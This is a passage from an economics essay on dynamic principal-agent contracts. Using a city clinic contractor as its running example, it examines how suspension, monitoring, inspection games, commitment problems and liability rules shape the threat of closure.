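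One limit of this argument is that the model leaves out the possibility that bad results reveal a bad agent. If the clinic's doctors are incompetent rather than unlucky or lazy, a suspension rebuilds the contractor's stake but doesn't make the doctors more competent. The model's best contract also uses many tiny suspensions, which would be unworkable for a clinic that has to recall its nurses each time. Cao, Sun and Tian (2024), in *Punish Underperformance with Suspension*, study contracts in which switching an agent between work and suspension is costly. Such costs would probably favour fewer, longer suspensions.

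Finally, the firm has to be able to commit to a suspension, because both sides may gain by cancelling it once it begins. Without commitment, Grochulski and Zhang find that a contract with suspension remains optimal if R is zero. If R is positive, the best contract has the firm decide at random whether to dismiss an agent whose balance has fallen too low.

### Watching so that the agent can stay

A city that cannot do without its clinic can keep it open and put an inspector inside. *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts* (Chen, Sun and Xiao, 2018) gives a real example from Thailand, where Accenture ran computer systems for Kasikornbank and the bank's own technicians occasionally came to watch the Accenture team work.

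In Chen and colleagues' model, costly accidents happen at random. They happen less often if the agent makes an effort, but never stop altogether. The principal can commit to a contract but cannot fine the agent. It can pay to watch the agent, which guarantees effort for as long as the watching lasts. The model assumes that accidents cost enough that the principal would rather watch the agent permanently than let it slack.

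While nobody is watching, each accident has to reduce the agent's balance by at least β = b/Δλ, where b is what the agent saves each year by slacking and Δλ is the number of accidents that careful work prevents each year. (This β is different from DeMarzo and Sannikov's.) Suppose slacking saves the contractor $1 million a year, and careful work reduces serious infections from five a year to three. The penalty is then $500,000 for each infection. Between infections, the balance grows at a rate of $1.5 million a year, plus interest, to offset the three penalties a careful contractor can expect each year. About four months without an infection make up for one penalty.

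A contractor with a balance of $1.3 million can pay for two infections in quick succession, but the remaining $300,000 would not cover a third, so the inspector arrives. While the inspector is there, further infections cost the contractor nothing, because they cannot be the result of slacking. But the city pays it nothing out of the balance, which grows only by interest. The inspector leaves once the balance is back at $500,000.

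With an interest rate of 10 percent, that takes about five years. The recovery is slow because, as in a suspension, the principal has no incentives to provide and adds only interest to the balance. The contractor dislikes being watched because it pushes payment far into the future, so the prospect of the inspector helps to keep it careful when it is unwatched.

If the principal and the agent are equally patient, a lottery does just as well. When an accident takes the balance below the penalty, the principal chooses at random between restoring it to the penalty level and watching the agent for ever. A principal that is more patient than the agent may want to start watching earlier, while the balance still covers another penalty. This keeps the balance well above zero, where recovery takes longest. If watching is cheap enough, the principal should watch from the first day and never stop, paying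 for inspectors but leaving the agent no rent.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the principal never closes the agent in any of these cases. They point out that in similar models without monitoring, a principal facing an agent with almost nothing left to lose has to shrink the firm or hold a lottery over replacing the agent. Here, the principal watches the agent instead.

Monitoring long before the balance runs out can also make closure rarer. *Monitoring in Dynamic Financial Contracts* (Fahim, Gervais and Krishna, 2023) studies controls that make misconduct harder, rather than audits that punish it afterwards. In the model, an agent runs a firm and can secretly take its cash. Investors choose how strict the controls are, and pay more for stricter ones. Investors close the firm when its financial slack, the losses it can still survive, reaches zero.

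Stricter controls leave the agent less to gain from misconduct, so its pay can depend less on results. Suppose the city requires the clinic's contractor to use an appointment system that prevents half of the corner-cutting, and so halves what the contractor saves by slacking. The city can then halve the gain after a good month and the loss after a bad one. The contractor still starts with 6 points.

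| Change after a good or bad month | Careful contractors closed within 6 months | Careful contractors closed within 12 months | Slack contractors closed within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −2 | 11% | 23% | 66% |
| +0.5 or −1 | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |

Halving the swings cuts false closures in the first year by about 90%. It also lets slack contractors last longer, which matters if some of them slack regardless of incentives.

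In Fahim and colleagues' model, the best level of monitoring is highest when the firm has a moderate amount of slack. If the firm has a lot of slack, closure is too remote to justify much effort to prevent it. The owners also have little reason to monitor when the slack is almost gone, because the firm is then worth very little. Monitoring should therefore increase when a strong firm starts to fail, and may decrease again as closure approaches.

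Fahim and colleagues cite several findings that fit the first part of this pattern. Vafeas (1999) found that company boards met more often after the share price fell. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) found that venture capitalists increased their oversight after poor results and gave control back after good ones. Bengtsson and Ravid (2015) found that venture capital contracts relied more on performance incentives when the investor was further away and monitoring cost more. None of these findings tests the predicted fall in monitoring close to the end.

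In the model, more productive firms choose more monitoring at every level of slack because they have more to lose from closure. Comparisons between firms can therefore show strict controls alongside good performance even where the controls did not cause it.

Unlike Fahim and colleagues, Chen and colleagues advise the principal to watch an agent specifically when it is on the brink. The advice differs because the principals have different options. Fahim and colleagues' investors can shut the firm and stop losing money, while the principal in Chen and colleagues' model always wants the agent to work and cannot close. A city with only one clinic is closer to Chen and colleagues' model. Even a city that is ready to close a clinic should hesitate to relax its controls in the last few months, because the harm then falls on patients rather than on investors who have already written off their money.

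### Watching for a reason to close

An audit after the fact deters shirking only if getting caught hurts the agent. *Optimal dynamic contracts with moral hazard and costly monitoring* (Piskorski and Westerfield, 2016) adds random checks of this kind to DeMarzo and Sannikov's model. The principal chooses how often to check, and more frequent checks cost more. An agent caught shirking ends up worse off than if it had left, because of stigma.

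The more often the principal checks, the less the agent's balance needs to depend on results. Incentives based on results can fall to zero, and then bad luck no longer pushes the agent towards closure. But the principal still ends relationships after bad results if doing so costs it relatively little. In Grochulski and Zhang's summary of the exact conditions, closure disappears when monitoring is cheap, stigma is severe and the principal's own alternative is poor.

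Stigma matters because a contractor near closure has almost nothing else to lose if an auditor catches it slacking. Suppose its stake has run out, but getting caught would cost it $400,000 in contracts with other cities. A monthly check that catches slack work about one time in five would then cost it $83,000 on average if it slacked, just enough to offset what slacking saves. This is another reason to publish the reasons for a closure, provided that the city distinguishes contractors it caught slacking from those that were unlucky.

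Here the city can still threaten to close a contractor for shirking, and monitoring supplies the proof it would need. If the threat deters a contractor, the city never has cause to carry it out. Monitoring also partly replaces closure for poor results, which would remove careful contractors too.

In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2023), the principal also chooses what kind of evidence to collect. A school principal, for example, could check whether a teacher arrives on time or sit in on a lesson, and could look for well-prepared examples or obvious mistakes. More precise evidence takes more resources to collect. The wage is fixed, so the principal can reward or punish the agent only through future employment. The agent would rather work hard than lose the job. An earlier version (Wong, 2022) uses the example of a medical board and a physician.

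If the principal wants effort throughout, the best policy is to look for rare bad news and dismiss the agent as soon as it arrives. The policy depends only on how long the agent has been employed, not on a running balance of small successes and failures. Over time the bad news becomes more precise and less frequent, so dismissals become less common and some agents never lose their jobs.

The principal waits for rare, strong evidence so that the agent has fewer chances to adjust how hard it works. Each time the agent learns something about its prospects, it can reconsider its effort, and the principal has to make sure that it is still better off working than slacking. The principal therefore pools weak signals until together they are strong enough to justify dismissal. Bad news can become less frequent because the agent has more to lose the longer it stays. Similarly, in the no-shirking condition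 from the clinic, half the chance of detection is enough if the stake doubles.

In Wong's model, perfect evidence would be infinitely expensive, so bad news is never conclusive. Even with the best possible evidence, every closure is therefore false, as it was for the clinics when the rent was large enough.

Wong's result also qualifies Radner's running-total rule, which works well for a patient principal when results are free. Greater patience brings no such gain when the principal has to pay for information. If both sides become twice as patient, the best policy runs at half the speed, and both are as well off as before.

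The models also differ on when dismissals are most likely. With a running balance, the risk of closure starts at zero, as in the clinic's first two months. In Wong's model, the risk is highest at the start and then falls. Mincer and Jovanovic (1981) found that the risk of losing a job falls the longer a worker has held it, which fits Wong better. This is only weak support, because theories in which workers search for better jobs, or learn whether a job suits them, predict the same thing.

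Wong finds that the principal should use a trial period if it can tolerate some slack work. Bad news during or after the trial leads to dismissal, and in some versions good news leads to tenure, which here means permission to stop making an effort. The principal offers tenure as a reward because it cannot raise the wage.

The city's choice depends on whether monitoring itself makes the contractor work carefully. An inspector in the consulting room does this, as does an appointment system that prevents six-minute visits. Either can replace the threat of closure, even when the contractor has nothing left to lose. An auditor who reads patient files in December can only report what happened in June, so audits need the threat of closure behind them and work best on contractors with a lot at stake. A city with a fixed number of staff should therefore rely on occasional audits for clinics with good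 records and place inspectors inside a failing clinic that it needs to keep open.

Audits also work only if the contractor believes that the city will act honestly on what it finds. Zhu (2018) shows that when only the principal sees the evidence and it cannot commit to a fair response, adding imprecise information that is sensitive to effort can lead to a best contract under which the agent makes no effort.

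## Will the principal close when it should, and only then?

A threat of closure works only if the contractor expects the city to close the clinic after poor work and to leave it open otherwise. In most of the models so far, the city can commit to a rule in advance. A city that can't commit decides after the harm is done, when closing the clinic costs money. It may forgive a contractor whose clinic it promised to close. It may also close a careful contractor's clinic because it wants the building, skip the inspections it announced, or fail clinics on flimsy evidence. Contractors who foresee any of this have less reason to be careful.

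### Forgiving once the damage is done

Suppose the city learns in December that the contractor has cut corners all year. Closing the clinic will not undo the harm, and replacing the contractor costs money. If a newcomer would probably be no better, the only benefit of closing is that other contractors, or this one's successor, will believe the next threat. That may be reason enough for a city with ten clinics, but a city with one clinic and an election in the spring will probably leave it open.

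Money already spent makes forgiveness more attractive. Economists say an organisation has a soft budget constraint when it can expect its funder to cover its overspending. Dewatripont and Maskin modelled this problem for lenders in 1995. For example, a contractor asks a city for $10 million to add a wing to a clinic. With good planning, the money is enough and the wing is worth $14 million to the city. With poor planning, the contractor runs out halfway and needs another $6 million to finish a wing worth only $9 million.

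The city would never agree to pay 16 for a wing worth 9. But once it has spent the 10, it can either pay 6 more for something worth 9 or get nothing, so it pays. The contractor can predict this before it applies, so it has little reason to plan carefully or to withdraw a poor proposal. Clumsy procedures can help. If a second payment needed a public vote that took a year, and the delay cut the value of the finished wing to 5, the city would refuse to pay the 6, and contractors would know that.

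Bank regulators have the same difficulty, and it gets worse when many banks fail together, a case Acharya and Yorulmazer studied in 2007. When one bank fails, healthy banks can buy its branches and loans at a reasonable price. When ten fail at once, few buyers have any cash, so closing all ten destroys far more value and the regulator has a stronger reason to keep them open. The city has the same problem if eight of its ten clinics have a terrible year, so a slack contractor is least likely to be closed when its neighbours are slack too.

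In 1991 the US Congress tried to limit regulators' freedom to be lenient with troubled banks. Under its prompt corrective action rules, regulators must restrict a bank more tightly as its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, runs down. Once tangible capital falls to 2 percent of assets, they generally have 90 days to take control of the bank from its owners. Some American states also have automatic closure laws for charter schools. But the trigger for banks is an accounting figure, and a bank that is slow to recognize bad loans can report adequate capital after its real capital is gone. The rules did not prevent heavy losses in the financial crisis, when the federal deposit insurance fund's balance fell below zero in 2009, though the losses might have been larger without them.

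### The able contractor who had a bad year

Better information can also make a city too forgiving. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that when it becomes easier for a principal to learn about an agent's performance, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats, because its refusal to renegotiate is less believable. This weakens the agent's incentives.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of all contractors are able and half are not, and at the start neither the city nor the contractor knows whether the contractor is able. The contract runs for two years, and the contractor slacks in the second because it has nothing left to lose.

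| Contractor | Chance of a good year |
|---|---|
| Able and careful | 90% |
| Able and slack | 60% |
| Not able, whether careful or slack | 30% |

Slacking in the first year saves the contractor $1 million, and keeping the clinic for the second year is worth $8 million to it.

Suppose first that the city sees only whether the year was good or bad. If it expects careful work, a bad year leaves only a one-in-eight chance that the contractor is able. A newcomer has an even chance, so replacing the contractor is in the city's own interest, and the threat is believable without a promise. Slacking raises the risk of a bad year by 30 percentage points if the contractor is able and has no effect if it isn't, so the average increase is 15 points. A 15 percent chance of losing $8 million is an expected loss of $1.2 million, which is enough to make the contractor take care.

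Suppose the city can cheaply send a senior doctor to review the clinic after a bad year. The doctor can tell whether the contractor is able, but not whether it was careful. The city will keep an able contractor, because a newcomer might not be able. But slacking does not make a contractor less able, so it no longer affects whether the contractor keeps the clinic. The contractor slacks, and the chance of a good first year falls from 60 to 45 percent. The city keeps slightly more of the able contractors, but this raises the chance of a good second year only from 49.5 to about 50.3 percent.

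The city would order the review anyway. After a bad year, the review has a one-in-eight chance of showing that the contractor is able, in which case the city would rather keep the contractor than find a replacement. If a good year is worth $6 million more to the city than a bad one, the review is worth about $112,000. If it cost more than that, a city that expected careful work would not buy it, and the threat would remain credible. A fall in the price to below $112,000 therefore makes this city worse off.

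Without the review, about 5 percent of the contractors the city hires are able but get dismissed because they were unlucky. The city has to accept these false closures to keep the others careful. The threat would be stronger if the reviewer could tell whether a contractor had been careful, because the city could then keep the unlucky contractors and still dismiss the careless ones.

Crémer applies the result to the theory of the firm, which asks when a company should make something itself and when it should buy it. A buyer usually knows less about why an outside supplier failed than about why its own workshop did, so the supplier may be easier to drop. Crémer (2009) later showed, in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, that cutting the flow of information can also give an agent stronger incentives to reveal what it knows.

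Cowen and Glazer (1996) found that agents may shirk more when the principal is better informed, even if the principal's resolve is not in doubt. In their model, an agent wins a fixed prize if its observed performance passes a critical level. Suppose a city renews any contract with a quality score above 70. If the city measures quality perfectly, the contractor has no reason to aim higher than 71. If the measurement can be off by 5 points either way, a contractor that badly wants the renewal will aim above 75. A principal may therefore choose to monitor less even when monitoring is free.

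### Closing for the city's own reasons

Careful contractors can also lose their contracts because the principal's plans have changed. *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) gives the example of the Nottingham tram. In 2000 the Arrow Light Rail consortium won the contract to design, build and operate the city's first line, and it delivered a working tramway. The later extension was too large to fit into Arrow's contract. In 2011 the public authority chose another consortium to build the extension and take over the existing line, and Arrow lost its contract but received compensation.

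Closures of this kind, like false closures, raise the rent needed for deterrence. If the city has a one-in-ten chance each year of wanting the building back, that rent rises from 11.1 to 21.1 at q = 0.1.

Bozzoli and Pommey study a more immediate loss, which is payment for work already done. In their model, the agent first decides how hard to work. The principal then learns privately how much it could gain by doing something else, and either finishes the project or cancels it. If the principal cancels, the results never appear, so it cannot pay the agent for good ones. It can promise a cancellation fee at the start, but it cannot prove to anyone what its alternative is worth.

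Suppose a clinic contractor runs a pilot programme that is worth 12 to the city if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Careful work succeeds 80 percent of the time and slack work 10 percent, and care costs the contractor 1.4. If the city always finished every programme, it would have to pay 2 for success to make care worthwhile, because care raises the chance of earning that payment by 70 percentage points. If the city finishes only a fraction φ of its programmes, the payment has to rise to 2/φ.

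The higher payment in turn makes the city more likely to cancel. Suppose the alternative is worth 4 on average but occasionally much more (an exponential distribution), and the city can cancel without paying a fee. The city then pays the contractor 2.34 for success, or 1.87 on average for a finished programme. A finished programme is worth 9.6 on average before this payment and about 7.7 after it, so the city cancels whenever the alternative is worth more than 7.7. But the payment is only a transfer between the city and the contractor, and the contractor's effort is already spent. Their combined payoff would be highest if the city cancelled only when the alternative was worth more than 9.6, which would happen 9 percent of the time. The city actually cancels 14 percent of the time.

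The city cancels too often because cancelling saves it the contractor's pay. A cancellation fee equal to the expected pay, about 1.8 here, would remove that saving, and the city would cancel only when it should. The city would not choose this fee on its own, because the contractor would keep part of the gain. Bozzoli and Pommey show that, in their model, contracts the principal can cancel freely always lead to too many cancellations, which they offer as a reason for laws that require a minimum fee. The usual arguments for such laws are about fairness or workers' dislike of risk.

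A principal sometimes voluntarily offers a fee for its weaker projects. If success were worth only 7.5, so that the programme was worth 6 on average, the city would choose a fee of about 0.5. Without the fee, the contractor would demand a very large payment for success, because the city has so little reason to finish such a programme. For projects worth even less, the fee can be so high that the principal finishes too many of them, and a legal minimum does not prevent this. If incentives are expensive and very good alternatives are rare, the principal promises to finish whatever happens.

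These results don't carry over directly to closure as a punishment, because Bozzoli and Pommey assume that cancellation destroys any evidence about the agent's work. Paying a fee after every closure would weaken the threat. If the city paid 20 to each contractor it closed, a contractor would need a stake of 120 for closure to leave it 100 worse off. The city could pay the fee only for closures without fault, but it would then save 20 each time it alleged misconduct, much as the holder of a bond gains by claiming that the agent shirked.

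The contractor may also be the first to know that a programme is going to fail. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, ask how a principal can get an agent to report this. The principal can get the warning without rewarding the agent for bad news only if it will not then intervene in a way that affects the outcome. In Bozzoli and Pommey's summary, a contractor that gives up its project must receive more than it would have earned by carrying on to a bad result.

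Early cancellation also weakens the link between the agent's effort and the project's outcome. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the principal should, if it can, commit to continuing some projects that it expects to lose money. A city that closed every programme as soon as it looked unprofitable would limit its losses on each one but give the next contractor less reason to work.

### Will the inspector come?

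Monitoring also has a credibility problem. Inspections cost money, so the city has no reason to pay for one if it is confident that the contractor is behaving well. But a contractor that expects no inspection has no incentive to behave well.

Game theorists call this the inspection game. Suppose that each month the contractor can gain 10 by breaking the rules. If the city inspects and catches a violation, the contractor loses the gain and pays a penalty of 40. An inspection costs the city 5, and catching a violation is worth 25 to the city because it can then prevent the harm. Each side chooses without knowing what the other will do.

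If the city always inspected, the contractor would never break the rules and the inspections would be a waste, but if it never inspected, the contractor would always break them. So the city has to inspect unpredictably and the contractor has to break the rules unpredictably, each doing so just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its two options.

Let q be the chance of an inspection. The contractor is indifferent when its expected gain from a violation equals its expected penalty:

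10(1 − q) = 40q

which gives q = 0.2. Let p be the chance of a violation. The city is indifferent when the expected benefit of an inspection equals its cost:

25p = 5

which gives p = 0.2 as well.

If the penalty doubles to 80, the contractor's condition becomes 10(1 − q) = 80q, so the inspection rate falls to 0.11. The city's condition doesn't contain the penalty, so the violation rate stays at 0.2. The city responds to the tougher penalty by inspecting less, which cancels the added deterrent effect.

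To reduce violations, the city has to make inspection more worthwhile for itself. If an inspection cost 2.5 instead of 5, the violation rate would fall to 0.1. Penalties that are expensive to impose make inspection less worthwhile, so violations rise. Suppose the penalty is closure, which takes 40 from the contractor but costs the city 10 to arrange. Catching a violation is then worth only 15 to the city, and the violation rate rises to a third.

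In the original game, the city loses 5 a month on average, either by paying for an inspection or by suffering harm worth 25 one time in five. If it could commit to inspecting slightly more than 20 percent of the time, the contractor would never break the rules and the city would spend only about 1 a month. Doubling the penalty would then cut its spending to about 0.56. Becker's case for rare inspection and severe punishment therefore holds only if the principal keeps inspecting even when it expects to find nothing.

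Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker have tested the prediction in the laboratory. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) starts from the many field studies that had not found less crime where punishment was harsher, a result the inspection game could explain. But two experiments led Rauhut and Junker (2009) to the conclusion in their title, *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. People who face a doubled penalty may become more careful without working out that inspectors will now check less often.

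A follow-up, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), examined inspectors' incentives. In theory, a bigger reward for catching offenders should reduce crime without producing more inspections, because each side's incentives affect only what the other side does. Relying on limited reasoning would be rash in the case of the clinic, because a contractor and a city that deal with each other for ten years have much more time than laboratory subjects to learn each other's habits.

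Bolton (1986), in *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory*, shows that the principal needs a random device that everyone can observe to commit to a given rate of inspection, and that a contract can partly replace this commitment. The city could hold a public draw each month to decide which clinics to inspect, so that anyone could see whether it had skipped one.

Without such a device, the contract can make inspection worthwhile even when the agent has behaved well. It must pay the agent less after a clean inspection than after no inspection, and the difference must be at least what the inspection costs. The city could deduct 5 from the contractor's fee whenever it inspects, and raise the basic fee to compensate. It could also limit the deduction to months with poor results, and would then have a reason to inspect in exactly those months.

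Bolton also finds that the risk of punishing the innocent does not by itself justify smaller penalties, though economists had suggested it as the reason real penalties are moderate. If inspections are expensive and the principal can commit to an inspection rate, the largest possible penalty can still be best, even for an agent who dislikes risk, because it allows inspections, and therefore wrongful punishments, to be rare. A principal that can't commit saves nothing on inspections by raising the penalty, and has to pay the agent more to accept the risk of being wrongly punished. The model favours limited penalties only when inspectors make mistakes and the principal can't commit.

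The city may also have to delegate the inspections. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an authority hires an agent to monitor and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. If there are 100 clinics, inspectors who visit half of them when 10 are breaking the rules will catch about 5, as will inspectors who visit a tenth of them when 50 are breaking the rules. The city cannot tell these situations apart, so inspectors who would rather stay in the office will visit only a tenth. A higher expected punishment can again reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum amount of monitoring the authority can obtain. If the inspectors care strongly about stopping offenders, the result reverses, and the authority can obtain only intensive monitoring.

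### Evidence that makes the city too harsh

A city that does inspect may close clinics too readily if nobody else can see what it found. *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?* (Zhu 2018) models a principal whose reports on the agent nobody can verify. The best contract pays a fixed salary and has the principal report "pass" or "fail" each period. After a fail, the agent is dismissed with a probability set in the contract.

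The contract has to leave the principal equally well off whichever report it makes, because otherwise the principal would always make the more profitable one. Since it gains nothing by favoring either report, it chooses the reporting rule that makes the agent work hardest now, which is to fail the agent at every sign that is even slightly more common when the agent slacks. When the contract is signed, the principal would like to promise to overlook weak signs, but it cannot, because nobody could tell whether it had kept the promise.

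The damage depends on the evidence. Suppose a serious incident occurs in 1 percent of weeks at a careful clinic and 5 percent at a slack one. The city then adds a weekly patient survey, which gives a low score in 50 percent of weeks at a careful clinic and 60 percent at a slack one. Slacking saves the contractor 1 unit a week.

| The city fails the clinic after | Careful clinic fails | Slack clinic fails | Loss per fail needed to deter slacking | Average weekly loss for a careful clinic |
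|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | 1% | 5% | 25 | 0.25 |
| A serious incident or a low score | 50.5% | 62% | 8.7 | 4.4 |

Zhu distinguishes between the statistical power of evidence, which depends on the ratio between the two failure rates, and its incentive power, which depends on the gap between them. An incident is five times as likely at a slack clinic as at a diligent one, while a low survey score is only 1.2 times as likely. But the survey has the larger gap, 10 percentage points compared with 4 for incidents, so a city that wants the most effort this week will not ignore the survey.

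Because closing a careful clinic destroys value, the survey makes deterrence nearly eighteen times as expensive. If careful work is worth less than 4.4 a week to the two sides together, they are better off signing a contract under which a fail never leads to closure. The contractor then slacks, even though the city knows more than it did before the survey.

The result depends on a strict test of which promises a principal can credibly make. Levin (2003) and others used a weaker test for similar relationships and found that better monitoring never does harm. Zhu argues that the weaker test implausibly assumes the principal can stick to its reporting rule.

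Delaying the city's verdict doesn't solve the problem. If the city sees every weekly result but reports only once a quarter, the first twelve weeks' work is already done when it reports, so it will judge the contractor on the last week alone. A contractor that foresees this will slack until then. But the city can gain by collecting less information. If it looks only at the running total once a quarter, it can't single out one bad week, and a low total over thirteen weeks is much better evidence of slack work than a low score in one. A longer interval makes the evidence even stronger, but the contractor gives less weight to a threat that is further away.

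## Which misconduct can the threat of closure not deter?

Even a city that closes a clinic whenever it discovers misconduct, and never otherwise, cannot deter everything. The threat stops a contractor from an act worth g only if

g ≤ δqS

This is the no-shirking condition with g in place of the savings from slack work. Misconduct therefore benefits the contractor if the gain is large enough, the contractor would lose little from closure, or the city is unlikely to find out. Some contractors can also lower q by faking evidence, or lower S by coming back under a new name after closure.

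### A fraud worth 40

In the earlier figures, counted in units of $100,000, slack work saved the contractor 10 a year, the city discovered one slack year in ten, and the contractor's stake was 111. The contractor's expected loss from misconduct, δqS, was therefore 10. Suppose the contractor can also gain 40 by billing the city for imaginary patients, with the same chance of discovery. The fraud pays because the gain exceeds the expected loss. To deter it, the city would have to discover 40 percent of such frauds or raise the stake to 444. A stake of 444 requires a rent of 44.4 a year, which is more than the city would lose from a single fraud.

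Increasing inspection costs less than raising the rent. If each unit of q costs 20 a year, as before, raising q to 0.4 adds 6 a year to the city's bill, while raising the rent adds 33. The cheapest mix is a q of about 0.47 and a rent of 9.4, which together cost about 19. Deterring slack work alone cost at least 9.4, so the bill doubles when the temptation is four times as large.

The city could also limit what the contractor can take. If an outsider had to approve all claims above a certain total, and the contractor could steal no more than 10 before reaching it, the original stake would be enough.

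Closure is the same punishment for a large fraud as for a small one. A contractor that has already stolen 40 faces the same closure if it steals 80, so only a higher chance of discovery would deter it from stealing more. This is a reason to respond to minor offences with fines or suspensions and keep closure for serious ones.

### Harm that patients bear

The contractor's calculation does not include the harm to patients. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the same problem for people who cannot pay for the accidents they cause. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on safety.

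Closure similarly caps the contractor's losses. Suppose a better steriliser costs 2.5 a year and cuts the annual chance of a deadly outbreak from 3 percent to 1 percent. If an outbreak does harm worth 1,000, the steriliser prevents an average of 20 a year in harm and is well worth buying. But if the city closes a clinic after any outbreak, the contractor loses only 100 (its stake of 111, discounted by a year). The steriliser then saves the contractor an average of 2 a year, which is less than its price, so the contractor doesn't buy it.

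The contractor would buy the steriliser if the city closed clinics only when an outbreak occurred and the steriliser was missing. Buying it would then remove a 3 percent chance of losing 100, which is worth 3 a year. Shavell finds the same difference between strict liability, under which injurers pay for every accident they cause, and the negligence rule, under which they pay only if they took too little care. Injurers need fewer assets before they will take proper care under the negligence rule, because taking care frees them from liability altogether. Under either rule, a contractor would still refuse a steriliser that cost 5, although it would prevent four times that much harm.

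The city could simply require every clinic to have one. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares safety rules of this kind with liability after the fact. An injurer who spends x on care causes harm h with probability p(x), and the victim sues with probability q. If the injurer has assets y, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

A low q or a low y makes the injurer less careful. A safety rule avoids this problem because the injurer must meet the standard before it may operate. But the regulator in the model cannot tell how dangerous each injurer is, so it has to set one standard for everybody. Suppose a clinic that only gives vaccinations should spend 1 a year on infection control and one that performs surgery should spend 7. A standard of 4 wastes money at the first clinic and leaves patients at risk at the second. Under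 liability, each clinic would consider what it knows about its own risks, though both would spend too little.

Shavell finds that regulation alone is best if q or y is very low. If the shortfall is smaller, the regulator should use both regulation and liability. It can then set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone, because the fear of liability leads the more dangerous injurers to exceed it. For example, the city could require each clinic to spend 3 and rely on the threat of closure to make the surgical clinic spend more. This works only if the surgical clinic's contractor has enough to lose.

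Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, adds administrative costs to the comparison and concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Such constraints are expensive to enforce, however, because the city has to check every clinic for a steriliser, whereas under a negligence rule it checks only the clinics that have had an outbreak. Shavell (2012) describes this advantage in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*.

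Rules can also protect contractors from mistaken closures. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that errors by courts make liability unpredictable and so discourage useful activity. They conclude that in some situations a firm that meets a safety standard should be free from all liability. A city could similarly promise not to close any clinic that had met its standards, which might attract contractors who would otherwise find the risk too great.

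The city can give the contractor more to lose instead of adding rules. It could require minimum assets, but this keeps out small operators who could pay for the average harm they cause, though not for the worst case. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but causes only about $100,000 on average. A $2 million requirement would exclude owners who were willing to pay the $100,000. Making a parent company liable avoids excluding small operators, if the parent has assets and can control what the contractor does.

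Compulsory insurance makes the contractor pay for the expected harm through its premiums. If the insurer can see whether the clinic has a steriliser, it will charge less when there is one, in effect taking over the monitoring. If the insurer cannot see this, a fully insured contractor has no reason to take any care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that requiring either minimum assets or insurance can exclude people with few assets from activities they ought to be allowed to pursue.

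These remedies don't help if nobody traces the harm to the clinic. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, from the "judgment proof" one, who cannot pay. An insurer that expects few successful claims will charge even a dangerous clinic a low premium, so only better detection or a safety rule will make a disappearing defendant careful.

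### The years before the contract ends

As with relational contracts, when the last year is known in advance, the threat of closure is weaker in earlier years too. The rent determines how many years of careful work the city loses.

Suppose a contract runs for exactly ten years. The city pays a rent of 22.2 a year, twice what it would need to deter slacking if the contract had no end. As before, slacking saves the contractor 10 a year, and the city discovers it one year in ten.

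| Years left after this one | What closure would take | Expected loss from slacking this year | Is the contractor careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 134 | 13.4 | Yes |
| 6 | 110 | 11.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 99 | 9.9 | No |
| 3 | 72 | 7.2 | No |
| 1 | 29 | 2.9 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The second column includes what the contractor expects to save by slacking in the remaining years. The city gets four years of careful work and six of slack work. If the city paid only 11.1 a year, the contractor would slack from the first day of any contract with a known end, however distant.

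A contract without a fixed end is much better at keeping the contractor careful for the same money. If there were a one-in-ten chance each year that the city would need the building back, the contract would also last ten years on average. The rent of 21.1 calculated earlier for that case would keep the contractor careful throughout, because the expected time left on the contract would never get shorter.

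Real agents probably don't change their behaviour so abruptly. There is some evidence from jobs that continued after the threat disappeared. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) cites Ichino and Riphahn's (2005) finding that employees of an Italian bank were absent more often once they had gained protection against dismissal.

If the end date has to be fixed, the contractor needs something to lose after it. Deferred pay provides that, and so does a published final assessment if the contractor wants to work for other cities. A contractor that is leaving the business won't care about its assessment. In that case the city has to inspect more in the last years, or forbid acts that are especially tempting then, such as selling off equipment.

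### Gambling near closure

A run of bad results can also use up the contractor's stake, and a contractor in that position may take risks it would once have refused. Suppose its stake is down to 10 and it can put clinic money into a cosmetic surgery business, with a 40 percent chance of gaining 50 and a 60 percent chance of losing 50. The venture loses 10 on average. But the contractor can lose no more than its stake, and the city or its creditors bear the other 40. Its own expected gain is

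0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = 14

The agent will take the gamble at any stake below 33.3, where the two terms are equal. It also has no reason to try the venture on a small scale first, because if it put in 10 or less, it would bear the whole loss itself and should expect to lose money. Each dollar above 10 increases its possible gain without increasing its possible loss, so it does best to put in either nothing or the full 50.

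Gan (2004) similarly concludes that when a shock wipes out banks' current profits, they tend to choose either the lowest or the highest risk available. A city therefore can't rely on a gradual increase in risk as a warning.

Owners can also take money out while the gamble is under way. Esty (1997), in *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, compared two previously similar American savings and loan associations (lenders that take deposits) from 1983 to 1988. One converted to stock ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy, which eventually ruined it. It still paid significant sums to its controlling shareholders. Two lenders cannot show how common this was, but the payments illustrate how closure can come too late to take much from the owners.

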